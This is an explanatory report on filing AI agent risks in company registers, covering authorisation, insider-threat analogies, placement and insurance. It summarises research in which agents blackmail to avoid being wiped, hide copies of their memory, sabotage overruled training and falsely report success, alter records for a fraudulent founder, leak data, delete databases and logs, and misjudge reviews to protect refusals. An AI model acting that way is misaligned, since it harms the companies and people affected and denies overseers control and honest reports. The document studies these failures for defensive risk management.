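Authentication checks which identity is making a request, and authorisation checks whether that identity may perform that kind of action on that resource. Neither checks whether the action is part of the task.

OpenAI's hypothetical invoice agent would pass both checks when it renewed the software subscription. The payment system couldn't detect the problem because it doesn't have access to the instructions that define the agent's task.

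The same gap exists for employees, but companies can usually accept it. An accounts clerk may be able to pay many suppliers, and the company relies on the clerk to know which payments are part of the job and to ask when in doubt. If the company gives an agent the clerk's permissions, it relies on the agent's judgement in the same way.

A company can narrow the gap by putting more of the task into the permission. NIST's post mentions Rich Authorization Requests, a specification that allows much narrower permissions than traditional access tokens do. A company could use it to authorise a payment of $300 to one supplier for one invoice, instead of payments in general. But if the agent supplies those details and has misunderstood the task, it will request permission for the wrong action. If a person supplies them, they have to work out the agent's steps in advance, which is much of the work they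 hoped to delegate.

Another way is to limit the agent to the rights of whoever is asking. Goel gives the example of a company-wide assistant that can read all the source code. An employee who is not allowed to open a project could ask the assistant for its contents. A token that carries only the employee's own rights would prevent this. It would also have helped in the six agencies' scenario of the patching agent that deleted firewall logs, because the insider who made the request was not in the privileged IT group. It would not help if an administrator with the right to delete logs asked for a patch and the agent deleted them without being asked, because the token would carry all the administrator's rights, which are much wider than the task requires.

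### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is working on these questions but has not yet published a finished guide. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. They asked for comments by 2 April.

Several questions about AI agents concern ordinary account management. They include what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. Others are how to keep tamper-proof logs and how to link an agent's actions to the human who authorised them.

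Least privilege is harder to establish with the usual methods when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Payroll software does much the same thing every month, so an administrator can work out what access it needs. An agent that handles customer complaints might need the billing system for one complaint and the delivery system for the next. It can't work without access to these systems, but giving it constant access to both is excessive.

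Booth and colleagues also ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A stated intent could help a reviewer, but it comes from the same model that selected the action. An agent that has misunderstood its task may sincerely describe the wrong task, and a manipulated agent may give a plausible reason for a payment that an attacker wanted. An independent check would need to compare the action with a record of the task that the agent cannot edit.

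The proposed project covers agents inside an enterprise, where the company has more control. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources for now, so it would be of limited help to a company in Hugging Face's position.

The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST drew on those comments in its August post. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which the concept paper had listed as relevant. A second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) now offers a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and accepts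 feedback on a rolling basis. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) The project's status is still "Soliciting Comments", and in November Galluzzo still described the demonstration project as "planned".

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the responses to a NIST request for information about securing agents. It reports a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Respondents including the identity company Okta supported unique credentials, narrow authorisation and revocation at machine speed.

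### Access that nobody approved as a whole

A privileged-account review usually considers one account on one system, while an agent may work across many. Kurtz and Krawiecka list 37 risks that arise where AI systems meet identity management, including "cross-system privilege accumulation", in which an agent receives several permissions, each properly authorised, that together provide access nobody explicitly approved.

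Suppose the personnel department lets an agent read staff records so that it can answer questions about leave. The finance department lets it read expense claims, and IT lets it send email outside the company. Each permission is fairly modest, but together they let the agent send employees' personal and financial details to anyone, which no department approved. An agent with access to ten systems has ten permissions to review but 45 possible pairs of systems, and larger combinations as well.

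When a company builds its risk register from individual systems, each system's owner can truthfully record that the agent has limited access, and merging these entries won't necessarily reveal what the agent can do with all its permissions. An inventory organised by agent is more useful because it lists those permissions together, but somebody still has to consider what they allow in combination.

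A permission can also give an agent more power than it appears to. In one of Goel's scenarios, an agent runs in an isolated environment but can start the automated pipeline that tests and releases software, and that pipeline has credentials for the live systems. Permission to start the pipeline looks harmless in an inventory, but an agent that can also edit the pipeline's scripts may be able to change the live product. The inventory should therefore include what each connected system can do on the agent's behalf.

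Kurtz and Krawiecka rate privilege accumulation as critical, their highest level. They acknowledge that their ratings are structured expert judgements that they have not tested against large-scale incident data. They use "agent" broadly enough to count the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, caused by a faulty software update, as harm from an "ungoverned automated agent". Much of their other evidence concerns spies stealing ordinary software keys. Their account of how privileges accumulate is convincing, but they say little about how often AI agents misuse those privileges.

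### Do agents only inherit existing risk?

Some security professionals think that agents add little new risk. An opinion piece by Cosgrove (2026) is titled *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*. NIST's August post supports this view, describing shared credentials, permanent keys and overly broad access as problems that have troubled identity management for decades. On this view, any intruder or careless employee who found the token could have deleted the same data at PocketOS, so the company should fix its tokens and needn't treat the agent as a special kind of risk.

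Companies have arguably tolerated excess access because people rarely use it. Briefly's *The agent security mess* cites a report by Oso, an authorisation software vendor, which found that workers used only 4% of their permissions over 90 days. The report also found that they touched only 9% of the sensitive data they could reach, and that nearly a third of users could modify or delete such data. SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* argues that excess access was manageable because people work slowly, need rest and worry about the consequences of their actions. Agents can work around the clock and have no comparable reluctance to try a permission that nobody has used before.

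Agents may also use existing access in new ways. An employee who can open both the personnel and finance systems may never think of combining them. NIST's post describes agents as trying multiple paths to a goal, sometimes with unexpected tools or data. The coding agent in Pluto's example found that it could get around the protection rules by using its permission to change them.

Oso's figures are about people, so they show how much unused access is available to agents but not how much of it agents use. Finding that out would require comparing agents with employees who have the same permissions and do similar work. The reply therefore rests mainly on how agents operate and on individual incidents.

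Both sides would recommend removing the unused access. They differ more over what a company can copy from its existing privileged-account entry. The impact estimate is a reasonable starting point because the account could always delete the database, though an agent's speed may make the harm worse. The likelihood estimate needs redoing. It was probably based on the chance that an attacker would steal the credential or an employee would misuse it, but an agent that already holds the credential may use it because that is the quickest way to finish a job.

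## How far does an agent resemble an insider threat?

The insider threat entry in a company's risk register covers harm by people who already have legitimate access. It therefore fits an agent that deletes a database using its own permissions better than the account takeover entry does. But companies wrote their insider threat entries for employees, whom they can interview, discipline and sue.

### Malicious, negligent and manipulated insiders

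*Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers harm that people with authorised access do "wittingly or unwittingly", so it includes an employee who emails a customer list to the wrong address as well as one who sells it. Security specialists usually divide insiders into three groups, which Security Magazine lists as malicious insiders, who abuse their access on purpose; negligent insiders, who make mistakes; and compromised insiders, whose credentials or devices an attacker controls. It makes sense to widen the last group to manipulated insiders, so that it includes a clerk who pays a forged invoice while logged in to their own account.

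Official definitions of an insider mostly cover people. NPSA, the UK's protective security authority, defines an insider as "any person" who has or previously had authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, counts a person as an insider if they betray an organisation's trust through conduct that could cause harm, and argues that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". This is easy to accept for access and harm but less convincing for betrayal, because an agent that misreads its instructions hasn't betrayed anyone.

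Infosecurity Magazine reports that CISA revised its guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026 and added material on AI used to manipulate or deceive. The guide does not cover the risk from AI agents themselves, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). A company that builds its register from the guide will have to write the part on agents itself.

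### Which agent failures fit

An agent most resembles an insider threat when someone manipulates it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat", using its legitimate access to copy data or disable defences while it appears to work normally. Some precautions against the deception of a clerk also work for an agent. If either receives an email with new bank details for a supplier, somebody can phone the supplier on a known number before the company pays.

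When an agent misjudges a task, the result looks like negligence, since the agent goes ahead where a careful employee would have asked. Negligent insiders were the top concern for 74% of organisations in a survey by the security vendor Gurucul, described in Security MEA's *AI Becomes a Rising Insider Threat, Gurucul Reports 90% Firm Impact*. But calling someone negligent implies that they should have known better, and the usual remedy is training or a warning. With an agent, the company may never have written down the relevant rule, and the remedy is to add it to the task description or, better, to the permissions.

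An agent that repeats an action uncontrollably doesn't fit well under insider threat, because an employee might submit the same order twice but not ten thousand times overnight. Many companies already have an entry for software that overloads a system, where this failure would fit better. Theft of an agent's credentials belongs under account takeover if the thief uses them without involving the agent.

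An agent with an unintended goal most resembles a malicious insider, although the motives differ. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes CISA's description of insiders who intend harm for personal benefit or because of a grievance. An agent has no financial need, and a risk owner doesn't need to decide whether it can hold a grievance. The more useful similarity is that both may conceal what they did, as when a thief alters records. Employees who make mistakes often leave them in plain view, so controls designed to catch mistakes could miss an agent that hides its actions.

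*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that behaves correctly in every test but goes wrong in real use, because training gave it a subtly wrong goal. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. That conclusion follows from the definition, so it doesn't tell a company how common these agents are. Tests have caught plenty of bad behaviour in models that didn't hide it.

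The usual three groups also leave out the agent that acts as an accomplice. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a founder closing down his startup asks an agent to tell investors how much money they will share. The files include a record of a $35,000 transfer to the founder and a lawyer's instruction not to send the notice yet. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notice to all 11 investors and later removed the transfer from the accounts at the founder's request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In 20 runs each, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records every time, GPT-5.5 13 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never.

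The malicious insider in that case is a human, whom the register should already cover. But the existing risk estimate may assume that a dishonest manager needs help from a bookkeeper, who might refuse or report the manager. If an agent now does the bookkeeping, that assumption needs checking.

### The blackmail experiments

The best-known evidence that an agent can act like a malicious insider comes from experiments Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers placed models in fictional companies, gave them a goal and access to tools such as email, and created conflicts that the models could resolve by doing harm. The scenarios involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder.

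*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes some of the models' reasoning from one version of the blackmail test. The agent reads and answers a company's emails, and its stated goal is to serve American interests. It learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him, raise its concerns with management or accept the decision. One model called blackmail "an ethical gray area" but reasoned that being decommissioned would permanently end its ability to pursue its goal.

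Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports blackmail rates of 79% to 96%, which probably describes only the worst performers. The paper also cites a follow-up with ten models, in which the rate was about 39% before the researchers added any safeguard. It notes that models often disobeyed direct orders not to cause harm.

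These tests were contrived because they gave the agent a strong goal, an imminent threat to that goal and a secret it could use, which rarely occur together in a real office inbox. Kutasov and colleagues think that the Claude models treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This result comes from one model in one scenario, but it is a reason to test an agent under the name and instructions it will have in deployment.

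The models also blackmailed more often when their written reasoning treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test, which is evidence that they were not only playing a part. For a risk owner, the experiments show that some 2025 models would knowingly misuse legitimate access even with no attacker involved. The percentages do not predict how often an ordinary email agent will do so.

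### How the results have moved

Newer models do much better on the original tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never took the harmful action. To explore why, they retrained Claude Sonnet 4, which had misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained why the harmful action was wrong, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked as well.

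Two models that both score near zero on a blackmail test can still behave differently in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero after training on scenarios much like the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A buyer who sees the same blackmail score for two models should therefore ask how each achieved it.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios on models from several vendors and found no harmful action in 48 runs. With so few runs, the average rate could still be as high as about 6%, and the paper calls for harder and less public scenarios. Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%.

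Lynch and colleagues then looked for new failures in 14 models from six developers. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to a training experiment, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted where it can post. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run it replaced a file with zeros, so that the training appeared to succeed but had no effect. It then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly. All 12 models tested on this scenario interfered without permission at least twice in 20 runs, though all except Gemini nearly always told the team.

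In another scenario, the agent's company appears to be about to publish a misleading safety claim. Models sent confidential information outside the company in nine of 260 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined them against particular models, so these figures can't be used to rank the models or estimate how likely such failures are. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also included a suspicion that it was in a test.

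Current models mostly no longer resort to blackmail in the published test, but they still sometimes override the people in charge when a scenario gives them a reason to object. In at least one real case resembling the staged ones, an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to the software project matplotlib.

### What insider programmes rely on

US government agencies must run insider threat programmes that cover deterrence, detection and mitigation, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024). Pistillo and colleagues list some of the measures agencies use: vetting people before giving them access to secrets, continuing to check them afterwards, monitoring what they do on classified networks and trying to intervene when someone seems to be heading towards a harmful act.

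A company can vet an agent by testing it. Pistillo and colleagues recommend trying to provoke the agent into misusing its access in the setting where it will work. One advantage over vetting a person is that the company can run the same agent through a thousand difficult situations and discard the results. But the agent may recognise the test, and the result applies only to the version tested. A supplier's update could change the agent's behaviour overnight, so a test result may go out of date much sooner than an employee's background check.

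Deterrence depends on having something to lose, and an agent has no salary, career or liberty. In the blackmail scenario, the closest equivalent to dismissal was the plan to wipe the model, and that plan led to the blackmail. A company can still deter the people around the agent, including its owner and anyone who might use it to commit fraud.

Reaching an insider before they do harm may work better. In the follow-up with ten models, giving the agent an independent channel for raising concerns cut the blackmail rate from 38.73% to 1.21%. But a channel doesn't always suffice. In one run of the safety-claim scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 took its concern to the company's leaders, who told it they were satisfied with the result. It later tried to email outside auditors and, when the system blocked the message, helped a nervous employee raise the issue with other companies. Like the agent in the sabotage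 scenario, it had objected openly before taking these steps, so repeated objections in an agent's logs are a good reason to review its access.

TechRepublic's *AI Agents Are Creating Insider Security Threat Blind Spots, Research Finds* describes how vendors such as Exabeam have extended behaviour monitoring, which flags departures from a user's normal baseline, to software accounts. This method is weaker for agents because their work may vary a great deal between tasks. If an agent has always exceeded its task, that behaviour will also be part of its baseline. Comparing each action with the task is more informative, and a company can log an agent's tool calls more completely than an employee's working day.

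*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that AI insiders will be better than people at learning to avoid detection, because they can take in more information and spot patterns in it. If so, logs that an agent can read or edit would be a poor safeguard.

A company can dismiss an agent faster than an employee because there is no notice period and an administrator can cancel its access at once. The company still needs to check what the agent left behind. In a simulated shutdown by Lynch and colleagues, a Gemini agent copied its memory files to a public site, and when its operator told it to remove them, it made a secret copy elsewhere. A replacement built on the same model may also have the same fault.

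A company can't sue an agent or recover money from it. OpenAI writes in its enterprise guide that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome". An insider-threat entry that assumes the company will recover some of the loss from the culprit would therefore understate the harm from an agent.

### Speed and identical copies

Many insider-threat programmes work slowly. One security executive told SecureWorld that most organisations reconstruct what an insider did only after the personnel or legal department raises a concern. That may be soon enough to stop an employee who copies a few files each week, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the live database in nine seconds.

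A company that discovers an agent has misused its access should suspect every agent with the same model and similar instructions, because they may all have the same fault, whereas one dishonest clerk is little reason to suspect the others. But the agents won't necessarily behave identically. In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 altered records in some runs, refused to help in others, and in at least one run warned the investors from the founder's own laptop. A company that watched only one run could have misjudged the model.

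Shared faults also weaken the common insider defence of requiring a second person's approval. This defence works because two employees are unlikely to have the same reason for breaking a rule. Lynch and colleagues tested AI models as reviewers by showing them records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asking whether it had complied. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt stated that answering no would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 85.6% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, it answered wrongly 16.7% of the time.

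A stricter definition of compliance reduced the errors to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to answer. Models from other developers made far fewer errors, although the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models were especially likely to care about. An agent's second approver should therefore be a person, a fixed rule or at least a different model.

One advantage of copies is that once someone finds and corrects a fault, the company can apply the correction to all of them on the same day, faster than it could retrain its staff.

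### Should companies treat agents like staff?

Pistillo and colleagues argue in a memorandum that US government agencies should treat the AI models they deploy as potential insiders. Most of the group work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Models now work on classified networks, have authorised access to sensitive information and can take actions that their operators did not intend. The memorandum describes the resulting risk as "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. Most existing insider-threat programmes define an insider as a person, so a model might escape the checks that apply to a clerk with the same access. Several of the executives SecureWorld interviewed also count agents as insiders, and 45% of organisations in the Gurucul survey classed AI assistants and generative AI tools as an insider risk.

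OpenAI advises companies not to treat agents' identities as equivalent to employees' identities. An employee proves who they are by signing in, usually through one company-wide system. OpenAI recommends that an agent instead prove which software is running and where, then receive a short-lived credential for a particular task. The agent's identity should also record its components and the person it is working for. An agent given an ordinary staff account may inherit the access every employee gets, such as to the company directory and shared folders, and keep it between tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly cautions that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

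The two positions conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI also recommends thinking of an agent as an actor within the company when working out what could go wrong, which is close to what Pistillo and colleagues want. Their memorandum recommends testing, monitoring and technical controls, none of which requires giving the agent a staff account. They are right that an agent with the same access as a clerk can cause the same losses, but their word "indistinguishable" goes too far, because the causes and the effective responses often differ. A company can include an agent in its insider programme while managing the agent's credentials as software.

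Treating agents like staff could also obscure who is responsible when something goes wrong. If a company blames an agent for an unauthorised payment, it may not ask who gave the agent access to the payment system and who was supposed to monitor it.

### What to borrow from an insider entry

The most useful part of the insider-threat model for AI agents is its starting assumption that harm comes from authorised access and may be accidental. An agent's entry in the risk register should also include monitoring after login, independent approval and an offboarding procedure. It should replace background checks with repeated tests of the agent in its actual setup, and leave out discipline, legal action against the culprit and warning signs such as debt.

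For example, a company might have an agent that reviews contracts and can email people outside the company. A risk register entry might describe the agent objecting to a clause, the legal team overruling it, and the agent sending the contract to the other party anyway. The vulnerability is that nothing outside the agent checks its external emails, and the consequences are a breach of confidence and a weaker negotiating position. For an employee, the entry might list a confidentiality agreement as a control, but for the agent, the company would need a control that can block the email.

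## Where in the register does the risk belong?

An entry for privileged accounts or insiders describes only part of the risk from an AI agent. A company could also file the agent under supplier risk, operational risk or a category of its own. The choice matters because the category often determines who receives the entry, and that person may not be able to do anything about the risk.

### Five placements compared

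The table gives a typical owner for each placement, though job titles vary. The last column lists other categories where someone might record the same loss.

| Placement | Likely owner | What it captures | What it misses | Where the loss may appear again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | Head of identity and access management | Excess permissions; stolen or forgotten credentials | Actions that the permissions allow but the task does not | Insider threat; external attack |
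| Insider threat | Head of the insider programme | Misuse of legitimate access; concealment | Runaway repetition; faults in a supplier's product | Fraud; privileged access |
| Supplier risk | Supplier manager | Faulty updates; compromised components; outages | The company's own task descriptions and permissions | External attack; business continuity |
| Operational or model risk | Head of the business process, or a bank's model-risk team | Failed processes; wrong outputs | Attackers who adapt and try again | Fraud; system failure |
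| Separate AI category | Head of AI | All agents together; faults that several agents share | Permissions in systems that other departments control | Any of the other four |

Supplier risk suits failures that start in something the company bought. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its access. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on earlier permission checks. The attacker can then use the agent's account-management functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A supplier manager could have insisted on a review or chosen another product, but can't correct the company's own mistakes of granting broad access and failing to separate the agents.

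It is also hard for a company to pass the blame for an agent's failure to a supplier. The company may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the customer misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. This is Rosanes's summary, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled, because the airline was responsible for the information on its website. A company that files all its agent risk under suppliers may therefore be recording its own liability as a supplier's.

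*When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), a post by the law firm Morgan Lewis, recommends comparing a contract's promises of compensation with each party's actual control over credentials, configuration, monitoring and incident response. The same comparison would help a company decide whether a supplier manager should own the register entry.

Operational risk is much broader. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, defines it as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. This covers an agent that renews a contract without authority, but it also covers almost every other incident involving an agent, including a break-in, so the category alone gives little indication of who should act. *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight*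 (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) quotes the full definition, which also excludes reputational risk. A company that adopted it would need somewhere else to record the reputational damage from an agent sending the police a false tip.

Banks use the term model risk for losses from decisions based on a model's wrong or misused outputs, for example when a credit-scoring formula underestimates how many borrowers will default. A model-risk team is well placed to check an agent's accuracy but may know nothing about the agent's access. PocketOS lost its database because an agent found a powerful access token, not because it produced a bad forecast.

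A separate AI category makes the company's agents visible in one place. Its main weakness is that the risk owner may lack the authority to manage the risk. A head of AI can often change an agent's model or switch the agent off, but usually can't narrow its permissions in the payment system. Quinn and colleagues want each risk owner to have both that authority and up-to-date knowledge of the risk, and suggest reviewing ownership regularly, perhaps monthly. They also recommend removing threats, vulnerabilities and audit findings that people have listed as risks, after talking to the register's owner. An entry that reads only "AI agents" is a good candidate for removal.

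### Counting each loss once

Suppose an attacker could trick an AI agent that pays invoices into sending $80,000 to a false account. The finance department records this risk as fraud, the security team records it as misuse of a privileged account, and the head of AI records it as an AI incident. The enterprise register then appears to show $240,000 in possible losses from an event that could cost $80,000.

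Merging entries too readily causes the opposite error. The same agent might also commit the company to an $80,000 contract that nobody asked for. Both events could happen in the same year and together cost $160,000, so the company needs both entries even though they involve the same agent and the same sum.

One way to find duplicates is to imagine a single event and count the entries that describe it. If there are two, one should hold the estimated loss and the other should refer to it. Control costs can be duplicated too. Quinn and colleagues allow a manager to combine response costs as a weighted average or a total, but if three entries each include the same $50,000 approval system, adding their costs would overstate the budget by $100,000.

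### What the frameworks imply

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, written by six cyber agencies, comes closest to recommending a placement. It favors using existing cybersecurity frameworks because agents run on ordinary software and hardware and face many of the same threats. It also advises companies to define in their policies who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. This advice counts against replacing the security entries with an AI category, but a company could still use an AI label to connect them. The guidance is limited to security, so it may not cover risks such as an unwanted contract renewal.

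The agencies sort agents' risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. These groups would work poorly as register categories because they overlap. The guidance illustrates privilege with the procurement agent that approved an attacker's payments, and behaviour with the patching agent that deleted firewall logs, but both agents were confused deputies. A company that used the groups as categories might assign the same problem to two people and expect different solutions.

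NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, recommends managing AI risks alongside others, such as cybersecurity and privacy, as part of enterprise risk management. It also calls for an inventory of AI systems, which a company could compare with its register to find agents without an entry. In August 2025 NIST proposed control overlays for AI, which adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to particular uses, including separate overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems. Such overlays are easiest to apply if the people who already run the security controls also own the related register entries.

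ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, provides a stronger reason to view AI risks together. To be certified, a company must have a process for assessing AI risks and must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. This is easier to demonstrate if the company can retrieve all its AI entries together, though the standard doesn't require them to share a category. Assessing effects on other people can also prompt the company to record harm to outsiders, such as the gym customer's lost place on the waiting list.

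Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that companies assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment and make humans meaningfully accountable for the agent. It also recommends dividing responsibilities among the people involved, both inside the company and at its suppliers. That division is a reason to choose the owner of each register entry by what that person controls.

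The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications comes from a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. Its ten risks include goal hijacking, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, cascading failures and rogue agents. Those five could easily belong to four different owners, so the list is more useful for checking a register for missing scenarios than as a reason to put all ten risks in one category.

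Banks have also long sorted past losses into the Basel Committee's seven types, which include external fraud, internal fraud, business disruption and system failures, and execution, delivery and process management. A bank would probably classify a payment that an attacker tricked an agent into making as external fraud, an outage from runaway repetition as business disruption, and an unwanted renewal as a failure of execution. Internal fraud requires a deliberate breach and at least one internal party, so it is hard to apply to an agent that pursued an unintended goal without any employee's help.

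The Basel types depend on the event, not the technology, so a bank can compare an agent's processing errors with those clerks made in the same job. The comparison would be harder if the bank moved the agent's errors to an AI category.

### What companies do

Surveys offer little evidence about where companies record these risks. Gurucul, which sells software for detecting insider threats, found in a survey that many organisations regard AI tools as an insider risk, but that doesn't mean they record them under that category. A 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher found that one in five insurance professionals had clients with losses linked to AI. Rosanes, who reports the figure, doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the question. The figure also covers AI in general, so it can't show how often agents cause losses.

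Insurance gives indirect evidence of where the risk belongs. In its report, AIUC estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may sit in conventional policies not designed for them. Some people in the industry have pointed out that AIUC has a commercial interest in finding such a gap. Still, the estimate suggests that most companies have so far relied on their existing categories of cover.

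### How insurers classify the same losses

Insurance is a practical test of the categories because an insurer has to decide which policy, if any, pays. Cyber insurance covers events such as data breaches and ransomware. Crime insurance covers theft and fraud. Professional liability insurance covers claims from customers who lost money through a company's mistakes, and the version for technology companies is called technology errors and omissions cover.

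Cyber policies usually require a security event, but an agent can cause a loss without one, particularly if it uses access that the company deliberately gave it (Reuters, in Carrier Management, 2026). For example, an agent assigned to repair security weaknesses might exploit one, move through the company's systems and expose sensitive data, with no hacker involved and perhaps no unauthorised access at the outset. The insurer QBE told Reuters that its cyber policies still cover conventional cyber incidents that result from AI. But if an agent working as designed makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat it as a non-cyber event. Morgan Lewis similarly suggests that a poor decision within an agent's authority may look more like an operational or professional liability loss.

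*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, applies this to PocketOS, whose database was deleted by an agent with valid credentials. Because there was no attacker, there may have been nothing to trigger a cyber policy. PocketOS's recovery costs would also raise a different insurance question from any claims by the rental businesses that lost their bookings. A register entry should therefore separate the company's own losses from those of third parties.

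Crime insurance shows a limit of the insider comparison. Wells (2026), in *AI‑driven fraud and corporate crime*, notes that policies commonly define an employee as a "natural person". If an agent takes over an employee's job and diverts money, the cover for employee theft may not apply, even if the loss closely resembles theft by a clerk.

*Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, an April 2026 guide from the insurer Chubb, matches common AI incidents with the policies likely to cover them. The table below combines some of its examples with the PocketOS and employee theft cases. Actual cover depends on each policy's wording.

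| Loss | Policy most likely to respond | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection makes a chatbot disclose customer data | Cyber | Whether the policy covers malicious computer acts and privacy claims |
| An agent deletes company data with valid credentials | Cyber, if any | There is no intruder |
| An AI tool pays the wrong recipient | Crime, or errors and omissions | Many crime policies do not cover pure error |
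| An agent in an employee's role diverts money | Crime, if any | The agent is not a natural person |
| An AI system gives a customer harmful instructions | Errors and omissions | The customer must show that the instructions caused the loss |
| A supplier's AI outage stops the business | Cyber, if it covers system failure | Whether the policy includes failures at suppliers |

Chubb recommends treating AI as a multiplier of existing insured risks, not as a separate niche. The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM reached a similar view in September. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that they described four AI losses that would trigger different policies, but did not specify which policy would apply to each.

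Insurers have also started to single out AI. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. This insurance mainly covers injury to other people and damage to their property. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the broadest, which excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The definition quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers trained systems that can create content or responses, so it probably includes the models in most agents. The exclusions matter more for an agent that controls machinery or publishes a false accusation than for one that deletes its owner's database. In July, an executive who had helped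 write the exclusions did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

Some exclusions in other policies are broader. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that several insurers have added "absolute" exclusions, which rule out claims arising from any use of AI, to policies that protect directors and officers. Berkley introduced one in 2025 that also applies to errors and omissions cover, which might otherwise pay when an agent's mistake harms a customer.

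Cyber insurers have mostly confirmed that they cover AI, sometimes with conditions. *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (Insurance Age, 2026) reports that Beazley launched a "clarifying endorsement", an addition to its cyber policy, in September. But Life Insurance International, citing the Financial Times, reports that QBE and Beazley have drafted tighter limits on certain AI-related claims. In an example from Infosecurity Magazine, a company with $5 million of cyber cover might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim. In November, the insurer Cowbell launched a separate agent liability policy for smaller companies. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, says it covers scenarios outside standard cyber and general liability policies.

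Insurers classify most losses by what happened and sometimes apply special terms if AI was involved. A register can likewise classify each agent risk by what could happen and label it as AI-related. If a company files every agent risk under AI, its insurance manager will struggle to see which policy might pay. Without the label, the manager may not notice that a new exclusion affects those entries. Where an entry lists insurance as the response, it should name the policy and confirm that the wording covers an agent acting with valid credentials.

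Insurance categories are only a partial guide, because insurers write them to limit what they pay. Fenwick also warns of "classification risk", the possibility that cover will depend on how the plaintiff words the claim. A company should choose the category that helps it manage the risk, and check its insurance separately.

### A rule for filing

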